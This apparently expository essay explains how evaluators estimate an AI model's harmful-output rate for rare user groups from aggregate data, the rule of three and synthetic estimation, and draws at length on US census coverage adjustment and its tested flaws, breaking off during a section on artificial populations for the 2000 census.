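# Estimating an AI model's harmful-output rate for rare user groups from aggregate evaluation data

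## Why evaluators borrow a rate for small groups

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them for harmful behaviour before release and often afterwards. Evaluators collect prompts and give the model's answers to a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The judge marks each answer as harmful or acceptable under a stated standard, such as a company's policy on self-harm. The harmful-output rate is the share of the model's answers that are harmful under that standard, for a specified set of users and prompts.

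Evaluators usually report this rate for all users together, as an aggregate rate. A very precise aggregate rate can still leave the rate for a rare group uncertain. A rare group is a set of users or uses with too few evaluated responses to estimate its rate reliably from its own data. Examples include speakers of a language that accounts for one prompt in a thousand and people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking and about 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain roughly fifty with signs of suicidal thinking and ten with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

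OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, but OpenAI built those tests from difficult cases and warns against reading the scores as frequencies in typical use. Other groups are missing from the data altogether. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues worked mainly from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software. That sample therefore includes no conversations from people using the model inside an unusual product integration.

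### What the rate counts

A model's failure rate depends on whether it is measured per response, per conversation or per user. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 0.2% of the time, independently from one response to the next. A conversation with ten responses then contains at least one harmful response with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. A user who receives a hundred responses in a month has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Real failures cluster in certain conversations, which lowers both figures, but the rate is still lowest per response, higher per conversation and highest per user. OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania show a similar gap, with signs in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of the users active in a given week. Those figures count signs of distress in users' messages, not harmful responses.

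Published evaluations use different units. In its standard tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI graded only the final response, while in its dynamic mental health conversations it graded every response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a harder case from the document Anthropic published with Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four of them, or 1.2%. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the per-response rate is the one that matters to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the published numbers.

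The choice of prompts affects the rate much more than the choice of unit. Evaluators write or select red-team prompts that are likely to make a model fail, while a traffic sample contains what users typed. Williams and colleagues list both kinds of results for GPT-5.4. Their hard prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

| Category | Harmful responses per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic | Harmful responses per 100,000 on the hard prompts |
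|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6,700 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5,700 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16,900 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the hard-prompt column into the traffic column. The hard-prompt rate is about 60 times the traffic rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, and in two categories the hard prompts produced no failures although real users encountered some. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore treats the two rates separately. It forecasts about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns on roughly representative traffic, and it warns that error rates on its hard test set do not represent average traffic.

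The rate also depends on how strict the judge is. Kaur points out that a judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher rate for the same model. Two groups' rates are comparable only if both were measured with the same unit, prompt source and judge.

### What a hundred responses can show

Suppose evaluators sample 100,000 responses at random from real traffic, and the judge marks 200 of them as harmful. The aggregate rate is 0.2%, and its sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17% to 0.23%. Suppose also that 100 of those responses went to a rare group, and that the judge marked none of them as harmful.

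The group's direct estimate, the rate computed only from its own evaluated responses, is 0 out of 100, or 0%. This is little reassurance, because a group with the aggregate rate of 0.2% would probably produce the same result. Its 100 responses would yield 0.2 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. The direct estimate also could not match a true rate of 0.2%, because with 100 responses it can only be 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. A single failure would put it at five times the aggregate rate.

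How bad could the true rate be, given a clean result? Medicine has an old answer to this, because surgeons often have to judge a procedure after a short run of operations without a complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder addressed to surgeons, credits the answer to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. If the true rate is *p* and the *n* responses are independent, the chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

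$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. With *n* = 100, it gives an upper bound of 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%), which is fifteen times the aggregate rate. The bound is the highest rate at which there would still be at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 100 responses. Rates somewhat below it are quite compatible with the data. If the group's true rate were 2%, ten times the aggregate, the chance of no failures in 100 responses would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

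A clean run is still evidence for a rate of 0.2% over one of 2%, because it is about six times as probable at the lower rate (82% against 13%). It does little to distinguish rates that are closer together. At a true rate of 0.4%, twice the aggregate, a clean run has a probability of 67%, which is too close to 82% to separate the two rates well. Kaur makes this calculation for whole benchmarks and finds that the number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate. To keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

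Evaluators would need about 1,500 responses from the example group, none of them harmful, to lower the upper bound to 0.2%. Since the group supplies one response in a thousand, a random sample would need 1.5 million responses to contain that many, more than the number of conversations Williams and colleagues analysed across four model releases.

All of this assumes independent responses, but a small group may consist of very few people. Suppose ten users each received ten responses, and outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to families of similar prompts, divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The hundred responses then carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to nearly 6%. Kaur calls this use of the correction a first approximation, but more careful methods also raise the bound.

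### Report, omit or borrow

An evaluator with such a group on the list can publish the direct estimate, publish nothing, or borrow a rate from elsewhere.

The standard approach is to compute each group's figure from its own data, according to Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Under random sampling, this direct estimate is unbiased, so its errors would average out over many repeated evaluations. But evaluators have only one evaluation, and its error may be large. The estimate's variance is inversely proportional to the number of responses, so direct estimates are imprecise for groups with few graded responses, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*.

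Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that publishing an upper bound instead of an estimate, for the sake of caution, can backfire when someone uses the bound in a further calculation. If we divide the 100,000 responses in the running example into a thousand groups of 100, the 200 harmful responses can fall in at most 200 groups, so at least 800 groups have none. Using the 3% upper bound as the rate for each of those 800 groups implies 2,400 harmful responses where the judge found none. The 3% is a correct bound for any one of these groups but far too high as an estimate for all of them. Winkler and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the sample, which they consider especially valuable when the count is zero.

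Evaluators often publish no rate for small groups, and combining even a few attributes quickly produces such groups. Herlihy and colleagues test a medical prediction system on a set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The set contains 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 groups formed by combining gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Herlihy and colleagues report that analysts tend to drop groups of that size or merge them into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. Harm to people in these groups can then go unnoticed. Leaving out a group's rate also doesn't stop others from borrowing one. A hospital or school that wants to know how a model treats its own users, and finds only the aggregate rate in print, will probably apply that rate without anyone having checked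 whether it fits those users.

The crudest form of open borrowing deliberately assigns the group the 0.2% rate measured for everyone. A better version accounts for differences in how groups use a model. The evaluator sorts all responses into cells, each covering people or prompts that are alike on recorded traits, and assumes that each cell has a single rate. (Census statisticians call such a cell a post-stratum.) The evaluator measures each cell's rate on all users, then averages these rates, weighting each by the share of the rare group's responses that fall in that cell. The result is a synthetic estimate of the group's rate.

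Suppose that the recorded trait is the topic, with two cells. Conversations about health and feelings make up 10,000 of the 100,000 responses and contain 110 of the harmful ones, a rate of 1.1%. The other 90,000 responses contain the remaining 90, a rate of 0.1%. Among the rare group's 100 responses, 60 concern health and feelings and 40 concern something else. Its synthetic estimate is

$$0.60 \times 1.1\% + 0.40 \times 0.1\% = 0.70\%$$

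This is three and a half times the aggregate rate, and the evaluator reached it without observing any failures in the group. The only data the calculation used from the group was its mix of topics, which is easy to measure even with a hundred responses.

Evaluators borrow a rate because it is more precise than one measured directly from a small group. If we take the group's mix of topics as given, the borrowed rate of 0.70% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.06 percentage points, because each cell rate is based on thousands of responses. A direct estimate from 100 responses at the same true rate would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, about thirteen times as large.

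Borrowing a rate requires the synthetic assumption, that the small group has the same rates as everyone else. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013), a review of statistical methods for thinly sampled places and groups, uses "synthetic" for applying one estimate, computed from all areas, to each area separately, as if the areas were homogeneous. In the example, the evaluator has to assume that 1.1% of responses in conversations about health are harmful for this group, as they are for everyone else. The small standard error doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. If the group's true rates were 3% for health and feelings and 0.5% for the rest, its overall rate would be 2%, but the synthetic estimate would still be 0.70%, however many responses from other people the evaluator added. The group's own hundred responses would probably not expose the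 mistake, since at a 2% rate they would contain no failures 13% of the time and only one or two about half the time. Statisticians can combine the direct and borrowed rates, but doing so also requires some idea of how far off the borrowed rate may be, and the 2013 review considers it usually impossible to estimate that accurately for a single area.

Evaluators can learn from the United States census, whose statisticians have borrowed rates in this way since the last century. They apply corrections measured for whole classes of people to states, counties and single blocks. They and their critics have checked the result, and Brown and Zhao (2008) concluded in *Alternative formulas for synthetic dual system estimation in the 2000 census* that the American population does not appear to be as uniform within those classes as the method ideally requires.

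## How the census applies national coverage rates to local areas

Every American census has missed some people and counted others twice. To find out how many, the Census Bureau sends interviewers back to a sample of neighbourhoods after the count and compares the people they find with the census records. In 2000 this follow-up survey covered about 300,000 homes. That was enough to measure coverage (how completely the census had counted people) for large groups such as Black renters in big cities, but far too few to measure it separately in each of about 3,000 counties.

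*The future of census coverage surveys* (Wachter, 2008) explains that statisticians designed these surveys to assess the census as a whole, not to produce local figures. From 1980 onward, amid lawsuits and changes in federal policy, the Census Bureau did use them for local figures, though it never adopted the results as official census counts. It gave outside researchers large parts of the data, so they could examine the method in unusual detail.

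### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Suppose the census lists 900 residents of a town. A separate survey of the same town lists 800, and clerks who compare the names find 720 people on both lists. The census therefore found 720 of the survey's 800 people, or 90%. If it also found 90% of everyone else, then its 900 names are 90% of the population, and the town has 1,000 residents. With *n*₁ names on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *m* on both, the calculation is

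$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{900 \times 800}{720} = 1{,}000$$

This is the dual-system estimate. Biologists use the same method, under the name capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

| | On the survey list | Not on the survey list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the census | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Not in the census | 80 | 20 (inferred) | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

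The estimate of 20 people missing from both lists comes from multiplying the 180 by the 80 and dividing by the 720. As Wachter notes, we should expect this number if a person's chance of being missed by the survey did not depend on whether the census missed them.

The Bureau tries to make this true by keeping the two operations separate. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the survey staff draw up their own address list instead of using the census list. But separate operations cannot make all residents equally easy to find. Suppose the town has 800 settled residents and 200 who move often. The census finds 95% of the settled residents and 70% of the movers, while the survey finds 90% and 40%. The lists again hold 900 and 800 names, but now 740 people are on both, so the estimate is 900 × 800 / 740, or about 973. This is 27 people too low because the movers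 are more likely than settled residents to be missed by both lists.

Statisticians call this error correlation bias. Spencer (2000), in *Total Error Model for Census 2000*, derives its size. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average chances of being on each list, and σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two chances from person to person, then

$$\text{relative error} = -\frac{\sigma_{12}}{q_1 q_2 + \sigma_{12}} = -\frac{0.02}{0.72 + 0.02} \approx -2.7\%$$

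Unequal chances alone do not bias the estimate, because the covariance is zero if either list reaches everyone equally well. If the survey had found 80% of both the settled residents and the movers, the estimate would have been exactly 1,000, even though the census missed far more movers.

If the Bureau knows who moves often, it can also remove the error by estimating each class separately. That gives 760 × 720 / 684 = 800 settled residents and 140 × 80 / 56 = 200 movers, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. In practice, the Bureau defines the classes by the traits it has on record. They are called post-strata because the Bureau assigns people to them after collecting the data.

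### The calculation in 2000

For the 2000 census, the Bureau formed 64 groups from race and Hispanic origin, home ownership, location and similar traits. It divided each group into seven categories of age and sex, which made 448 post-strata, and then merged some of the smallest to leave 416. The scheme, which Brown and Zhao reproduce, divided some people much more finely than others. Homeowners in the mainly non-Hispanic white class were divided among 32 of the 64 groups by region, city size and the rate at which their neighbours returned census forms. Asian homeowners nationwide formed a single group, so those in the same age and sex category shared a post-stratum whether they lived in Honolulu or rural Ohio. The Bureau could not just add more post-strata, because each would then have contained too few people from the survey.

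Real lists also contain false and unusable entries, which the town example left out. The formula for post-stratum *i* allows for them:

$$\widehat{DSE}_i = \frac{DD_i \, CR_i}{MR_i}, \qquad CR_i = \frac{CE_i}{CE_i + EE_i}$$

*DD*ᵢ is the number of data-defined persons, the census records with enough information to compare with the survey. *CR*ᵢ is the correct-enumeration rate. The Bureau estimates it by checking a sample of census records, counting the correct ones (*CE*) and the erroneous ones (*EE*), such as duplicates, and dividing *CE* by *CE* + *EE*. *MR*ᵢ is the match rate, the share of people in the survey whom clerks can find in the census. Multiplying *DD*ᵢ by *CR*ᵢ gives the number of real people on the census list, which is *n*₁ in the simple formula. The match rate is *m* / *n*₂, so the two formulas have the same structure.

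The census records outside *DD*ᵢ are imputations. Sometimes the Bureau knew how many people lived in a household but nothing else about them, and filled in their characteristics. Sometimes it had to fill in the number of people as well. In 2000, the Bureau also pulled out about 6 million records while searching for duplicate addresses. It later put 2.4 million of them back, too late for the survey to check them, and these count as imputations here too. Together, imputations made up 3% of the national count.

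Take an invented post-stratum with a census count of 100,000, of which 3,000 are imputations. If the correct-enumeration rate is 96% and the match rate is 91%, the estimate is

$$97{,}000 \times \frac{0.96}{0.91} \approx 102{,}330$$

The census missed 9% of the people in the survey, but it undercounted this post-stratum by only about 2,330 people because duplicates and imputations offset most of the omissions. This makes the net undercount sensitive to small mistakes. If the correct-enumeration rate were 95%, for example, the undercount would be about 1,260.

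A mistake of this kind affected the 2000 figures. Mulry reports in *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for the U.S. Census 2000* that the Bureau first estimated a national net undercount of 1.18%. It then discovered that its checkers had missed many duplicates, and its final estimate was a net overcount of 0.49%.

### From the post-stratum to the county

The Bureau next divides each post-stratum's estimate by its census count *C*ᵢ, imputations included. The result is the coverage correction factor. In the invented post-stratum it is 102,330 / 100,000, or 1.0233. The Bureau multiplies every area's count in that post-stratum by the same factor, and adds up the results for all the post-strata in the area:

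$$CCF_i = \frac{\widehat{DSE}_i}{C_i}, \qquad S_k = \sum_i C_{ik} \times CCF_i$$

Here *C*ᵢₖ is the census count of people in post-stratum *i* who live in area *k*, and *S*ₖ is the area's synthetic estimate. For a single post-stratum, the same calculation can take another form:

$$S_{ik} = C_{ik} + \frac{C_{ik}}{C_i}\,\bigl(\widehat{DSE}_i - C_i\bigr)$$

In this version, the Bureau starts with the area's count and adds a share of the post-stratum's undercount. An area with a tenth of the post-stratum's census records gets a tenth of the undercount.

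The 1990 survey estimated a net undercount of 0.04% for homeowners and 4.51% for everyone else, mostly renters. If these had been the only two post-strata, the correction factors would have been about 1.0004 and 1.0472. The count for a county with 40,000 counted owners and 60,000 counted renters would rise from 100,000 to about 102,850, while the count for one with 90,000 owners and 10,000 renters would rise to only 100,508. The corrections differ solely because the counties have different mixes of residents. The Census Bureau (2023) writes that local coverage under this method depends on the characteristics of the people "rather than a unique area-level effect".

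The method therefore cannot correct a mistake specific to one place. If census workers missed an apartment building, its block still gets only the standard correction for the kinds of people who live there, perhaps 2%. Griffin (2002), in the Census Bureau report *A.C.E. Revision II Analysis of the Synthetic Assumption*, says that the method does not correct random counting errors in blocks or counties. It is meant to remove errors that affect whole classes of people, which become visible when small areas are added together.

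### Differences between people and differences between places

A corrected local figure depends on two separate assumptions about the people in a post-stratum. The dual-system estimate assumes that they all have the same chance of being counted. If their chances differ and the same people tend to be missing from both lists, the post-stratum's estimated total is too low, an error called correlation bias. Applying one factor everywhere assumes that coverage is the same in every area. If coverage differs between areas, the local figures will be wrong even when the total is right, an error called synthetic bias. *A probability model for census adjustment* (Freedman, Stark and Wachter, 2001) also separates correlation bias from differences in capture rates between areas.

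Griffin uses two cities to illustrate the assumption about areas. It requires people in the same post-stratum to have the same net coverage in St. Louis, Missouri, as in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. Suppose a post-stratum exists only in these two cities and the census counts 50,000 people in each. The true populations are 51,000 in St. Louis and 53,000 in Milwaukee. If the dual-system estimate of the total is correct at 104,000, the factor is 1.04 and each city is assigned 52,000 people. The estimate is then 1,000 too high for St. Louis and 1,000 too low for Milwaukee.

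Suppose that correlation bias also lowers the estimated total to 102,000. The factor drops to 1.02 and each city receives 51,000. The figure for St. Louis is now correct, but only because its two errors cancel, and Milwaukee is 2,000 short. Griffin divides the bias of a local estimate into the same two errors: the error from applying a correct common factor to places with different coverage, and the error in the factor itself. Only the error in the factor affects the national total. Spencer proves that synthetic biases add up to zero over any set of non-overlapping areas that covers the whole population, so a correct national total is no evidence that the local figures are correct.

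Correlation bias was large in 1990. Wachter estimates that the census and the survey's estimates both missed about 3 million people, even after the allowance for people missed at random. He reaches this figure by comparing the survey, corrected for processing errors, with a national population total built from births, deaths, migration and Medicare records. By this estimate, the missing people included about 5.6% of Black men but only 1.0% of Black women. The national records do not reliably show where these people lived, so the Bureau could not assign them to the right counties.

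The Census Bureau tried to correct the totals for correlation bias in its final revision for 2000. It assumed that adult women had no such bias and raised the estimates for most adult men until the ratio of men to women matched national records. For Black men, the increase was 8% at ages 18 to 29 and 10% at ages 30 to 49, wherever they lived. Mulry points out that this correction relies on its own synthetic assumption, that the bias is constant within each class of age and race.

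### Several versions of the synthetic assumption

The assumption of equal coverage across areas has different meanings depending on what we measure coverage against. The Bureau compares the true population with the full census count, which includes both data-defined records and imputations. Brown and Zhao show that other choices are equally defensible and work out the consequences.

One alternative is to divide the post-stratum's population in proportion to the data-defined records alone:

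$$S^{1}_{ik} = \widehat{DSE}_i \times \frac{DD_{ik}}{DD_i}$$

The argument for it is that the Bureau calculates the post-stratum total from data-defined records, not imputations. There seems to be little reason, then, to use imputations to distribute that total among local areas.

The opposite argument is that imputations show where counting was difficult. Neighbourhoods with many unusable records probably also have many people who left no record at all. On this view the undercount should follow the imputations (*II*):

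$$S^{2}_{ik} = C_{ik} + (\widehat{DSE}_i - C_i) \times \frac{II_{ik}}{II_i}$$

A third alternative keeps each area's full count and distributes only the undercount by data-defined records. Its results are very close to the Bureau's.

All of these formulas give the same total for every post-stratum. Their local figures differ only where an area's share of imputations differs from the post-stratum's. In the invented post-stratum, 3% of the records are imputations. For a town with 10,000 of those records, 900 of them imputed, the Bureau's formula gives 10,233 people, the formula based on data-defined records gives 9,600, and the one based on imputations gives 10,699.

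New York City had neighbourhoods like this town. The percentages below are the changes to the 2000 census count that Brown and Zhao calculated for four of the city's counties.

| County | Imputed share of count | Bureau's formula | In proportion to data-defined records | Undercount in proportion to imputations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 9.0% | +2.4% | −1.9% | +4.3% |
| Kings (Brooklyn) | 9.8% | +1.3% | −3.3% | +1.7% |
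| Queens | 8.0% | +0.9% | −2.4% | +1.4% |
| New York (Manhattan) | 2.9% | +1.5% | +3.0% | +1.1% |

The census counted 1,285,415 people in the Bronx. Three formulas use the same survey and the same post-stratum totals to correct that count. The first adds about 31,000 people, the second, which uses only data-defined records, removes about 24,000, and the third adds about 55,000, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain. In Manhattan, where imputations were relatively rare, the second formula gives the largest increase of the three.

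Choosing between the formulas requires knowing how many people in each post-stratum really lived in the Bronx, and the census lacked that number. The national totals don't help because the formulas produce the same ones. A direct check would require a much larger survey in each area, and Griffin considers the necessary sample impractical.

Brown and Zhao compared two of the formulas by treating New York State as one area and the rest of the country as another, and assuming that a separate dual-system estimate for each would be correct. The formula based on data-defined records came closer to those estimates than the Bureau's did in 173 of 244 post-strata. This is some evidence in its favour, but the comparison also assumes that correct enumerations and survey matches are spread evenly between the two areas. Brown and Zhao don't say which formula is best. They think it reasonable to keep the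 Bureau's for lack of better evidence, since its results usually fall between those of the two main alternatives.

The Bureau had a record of every imputation in the country, so researchers could test whether imputations were spread evenly without relying on the survey sample. Brown and Zhao report that a formal test rejected uniform imputation rates within post-strata, with a p-value below 0.0001. A similar test found that the correct-enumeration rate also varied from place to place. The tests show that the choice of formula matters, but they cannot measure the error in any one county's figure. Other researchers looked for that error more directly, including Freedman and Wachter (1994), in *Heterogeneity and Census Adjustment for the Intercensal Base*, and Griffin's group at the Bureau.

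For 2010, the Bureau replaced post-strata with logistic regression, which predicts each person's chance of being counted from many traits at once. It made the change, Mule explains in *CCM Estimation Methodology and Additional Results*, because a regression can include more traits without a separate class for every combination. But people with the same recorded traits still received the same predicted coverage in every state until 2020, when the Bureau added terms for individual states. It published no coverage estimates for counties that year because, according to the National Academies, it judged the uncertainty from the model too great below the state level.

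### From census areas to user groups

An evaluator who borrows a harmful-output rate follows the same steps with different quantities.

| In the census | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Area, such as a county | Rare group of users or uses |
| Post-stratum | Cell, such as a conversation topic |
| Follow-up survey | Sample of responses marked by a judge |
| Coverage rate of a post-stratum, nationwide | Harmful-output rate of a cell, all users together |
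| Area's census count in each post-stratum | Group's number of responses in each cell |
| Area's corrected population | Group's expected number of harmful responses |
| Equal coverage across areas within a post-stratum | Equal harmful-output rates across groups within a cell |

The census differs most from AI evaluation in the rates themselves, because coverage is close to 1 and harmful-output rates are close to 0. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports errors ranging from an undercount of 5.04% in Arkansas to an overcount of 6.79% in Hawaii. Hawaii's ratio of counted to actual people was therefore only about an eighth higher than Arkansas's. In the earlier example of an AI evaluation, the harmful-output rate in one cell was eleven times the rate in the other. A county's population estimate can be nearly right even when the borrowed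 coverage rate is wrong, but a borrowed harmful-output rate can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

The undercount rate is a closer counterpart to the harmful-output rate, since it is also small and can be many times higher in one class than another, as it was for renters compared with owners in 1990. But it is a net rate, so duplicates can offset omissions and even make it negative, whereas a safe answer to one user does not offset a harmful answer to another.

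The Bureau also needs two lists because some people appear on neither. An evaluator already has every response in the sample and only needs a judge to label each one. If two judges may both miss harm, they can serve as the two lists. However, an evaluator may have to estimate a group's mix of topics from a sample, while the Bureau has a full count of each county's residents by post-stratum. If the rare group's 100 responses in the earlier example are a random sample of its use, the 60% share for health and feelings has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That adds an uncertainty of about 0.05 percentage points to the borrowed rate of 0.70%, nearly as much as the 0.06 points from the cell rates.

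Spencer's result that synthetic biases add up to zero also applies to a rare group and everyone else, but the error changes the rare group's estimated rate far more. If the group accounts for 100 of 100,000 responses and its true rate is 2% instead of the borrowed 0.70%, the synthetic estimate undercounts its harmful responses by 1.3. It overcounts everyone else's by the same 1.3, which raises their estimated rate by only about 0.001 percentage points.

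## What happened when the census assumption was tested

Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for ways to test synthetic estimates without a correct count for each area. Some studied problems that the Bureau records in every area, such as unreturned census forms. Others built artificial versions of the country in which they knew every area's true population. In 2020 the Bureau dropped the synthetic assumption for whole states and let each state's interviews influence its result.

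### Differences between areas within a post-stratum

Because a census cannot record the people it missed, Freedman and Wachter looked at signs of trouble that it does record, such as answers that the Bureau had to fill in. They compared states on six such indicators from the 1990 census, within 357 post-strata, and found differences that they called "quite large". Wachter and Freedman (2000), in *Measuring Local Heterogeneity with 1990 U.S. Census Data*, repeated the test on areas of about 10,000 people, using a Bureau sample of 204,394 blocks with about 12 million residents. The 1990 coverage survey had reached only 12,964 blocks, far too few to compare small areas.

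Their 1,380 post-strata combined age, sex, race, home ownership, region and type of place, following the Bureau's own plan for adjusting the 1990 count. Suppose one post-stratum covers *L* local areas, area *i* has a true rate *p*ᵢ, and these rates average *p̄*. If a statistician assigns the same estimate *p̂* to every area, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_i (p_i-\hat p)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\bar p-\hat p)^2, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{L}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

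A larger survey shrinks the last term by bringing *p̂* closer to *p̄*, but it doesn't change σ². Wachter and Freedman estimated σ for four indicators. Each area's sample from a post-stratum had only about 16 people, so they first subtracted the variation expected by chance in samples that small.

| Indicator | Average rate | Spread between local areas (σ) | Spread between states (σ) | Spread between post-strata |
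|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a building with several homes | 28.6% | 22.3 points | 10.4 points | 23.7 points |
| Did not mail back the census form | 29.7% | 10.7 points | 4.3 points | 12.0 points |
| At least one basic answer filled in by the Bureau | 19.7% | 7.1 points | 2.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Whole record filled in by the Bureau | 1.1% | 2.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |

In a post-stratum with the average rate of unreturned forms, rates of 19% in one area and 40% in another would be quite ordinary, even among people of the same age, sex and race in the same kind of town. The last column measures the differences that the post-strata capture. The differences left inside the post-strata were about as large for the first three indicators, and three times as large for wholly imputed records. Wholly imputed records are the rarest of the four indicators, which makes their rate the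 most similar to a harmful-output rate. Its spread between areas was twice its average, which is possible only if a few areas had rates far above the rest.

Wachter and Freedman compare these figures with the sampling error of the Bureau's correction factors, which the Bureau put at about 2.0 percentage points. The Bureau's published margins for local figures included sampling error but not differences between areas. If undercounts varied between areas as much as wholly imputed records did, the typical error for one post-stratum in one area would be √(2.3² + 2.0²), or about 3.0 points. Quadrupling the survey's size would halve the sampling error but reduce the typical error only to 2.5 points. If undercounts varied as much as the filled-in answers did, the same expansion would reduce the typical error only from 7.4 to 7.2 points.

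Dividing people into more classes did not consistently go with smaller differences between states. For filled-in answers, the spread between states was 3.9 points with the 357 post-strata of the 1994 study and 2.9 points in the other study, which used nearly four times as many. For buildings with several homes, the spread was slightly larger with the finer classes. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to expect that recording a few more traits would make the areas alike.

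Wachter and Freedman therefore suggest that statisticians who cannot measure the leftover differences assume by default that they are as large as the differences between the classes. In the earlier AI example, the two cells had rates of 1.1% and 0.1%, a standard deviation of 0.5 points around their midpoint. If a group's own rate in each cell typically deviated from the common one by the same 0.5 points, independently in the two cells, its synthetic estimate of 0.70% would have a typical error of about 0.36 points, compared with a sampling error of 0.06 points. Deviations in the same direction in both cells would make the typical error larger.

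How far the 1990 results apply to undercounts depends on how closely the indicators resemble undercounts. A net undercount can be negative, but none of the four indicators can. Across post-strata, the Bureau's correction factors correlated at 0.60 with unreturned forms but only 0.07 with filled-in answers. Wachter and Freedman acknowledge that the correlation across places would be more relevant, but they lacked the data to calculate it. They also examined the coverage survey directly, at state level, and found spreads of about 10 points for omissions and 7 for erroneous records. Those figures are noisy, since about a quarter of the post-strata produced impossible negative variances. Both statisticians had testified as experts for the government in lawsuits over adjusting the 1980 and 1990 censuses. Still, they did not conclude from the spread alone that the raw count was more accurate, because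 uneven coverage causes errors in the raw count too.

### When a synthetic estimate beats the raw count

Suppose the census counts 10,000 people in each of two towns, and the true populations are 10,100 and 10,700. Multiplying both counts by the correct common factor, 1.04, gives each town 10,400. The sum of the two towns' errors falls from 800 people to 600, even though their coverage differs, but the error in the first town triples from 100 to 300. Whether adjustment helps depends on how large the average undercount is compared with the variation between towns, and on whether we care about the summed error or the error in the first town.

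Isaki, Diffendal and Schultz (1987), in *Report on Statistical Synthetic Estimation for Small Areas*, tested this assumption at the Census Bureau with data from 1980. They built an artificial population so that they would know the true counts. They assumed that the census had missed people in the places where the Bureau had filled in whole records, so they added people to each small district in proportion to the number of those records. They scaled the additions so that the national total for each combination of age, race and sex matched an independent estimate. They then compared the artificial population with both the raw census count and synthetic estimates based on 30 classes of age, race and sex.

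| Areas | Average error, raw count | Average error, synthetic | Largest error, raw count | Largest error, synthetic | Share of areas where the raw count was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1.47% | 0.53% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 16% |
| 3,137 counties | 1.28% | 0.86% | 22.4% | 21.9% | 38% |
| 3,595 small districts in Mississippi | 1.73% | 2.61% | 100% | 100% | 55% |

The synthetic method cut the average error for states by almost two thirds. The raw count would have given six seats in the House of Representatives to the wrong states, compared with two for the adjusted figures. The average error for counties also fell, but the largest county error barely changed, and the adjustment made the figure less accurate in more than a third of counties. Results were similar for a second artificial population, in which Hispanic residents had a higher undercount.

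The synthetic method did worst in the smallest areas. In the median Mississippi district, the raw count was off by only 0.05%. Most districts had few imputed records, which in this invented country meant that almost nobody was missing, but the method added people to them anyway. Isaki and colleagues judged the raw count better for small districts in both states they tested, Mississippi and North Dakota, though they noted that these states have few big-city districts, where an undercount is likely to be larger.

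In these tests, Isaki and colleagues initially assumed that the Bureau knew each class's national total exactly, which favoured the method. When they instead simulated a survey of about 1.1 million people, the average county error rose only from 0.86% to 0.87%, but the classes that worked best changed. With exact totals, 96 classes based on region, race and size of place gave a lower average error for states than the 30 classes based on age, race and sex (0.44% against 0.53%). With the simulated survey, the 96 classes had fewer interviews each and their error rose to 0.60%, while the error for the 30 classes stayed at 0.53%.

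### Six artificial populations for the 2000 census

Griffin used artificial populations again when the Bureau was deciding whether to use its revised coverage estimates for 2000. He took the omissions and erroneous records that the survey had found in each post-stratum and distributed them among areas in proportion to surrogate variables. These are quantities the Bureau knows for every area and expects to vary with coverage.

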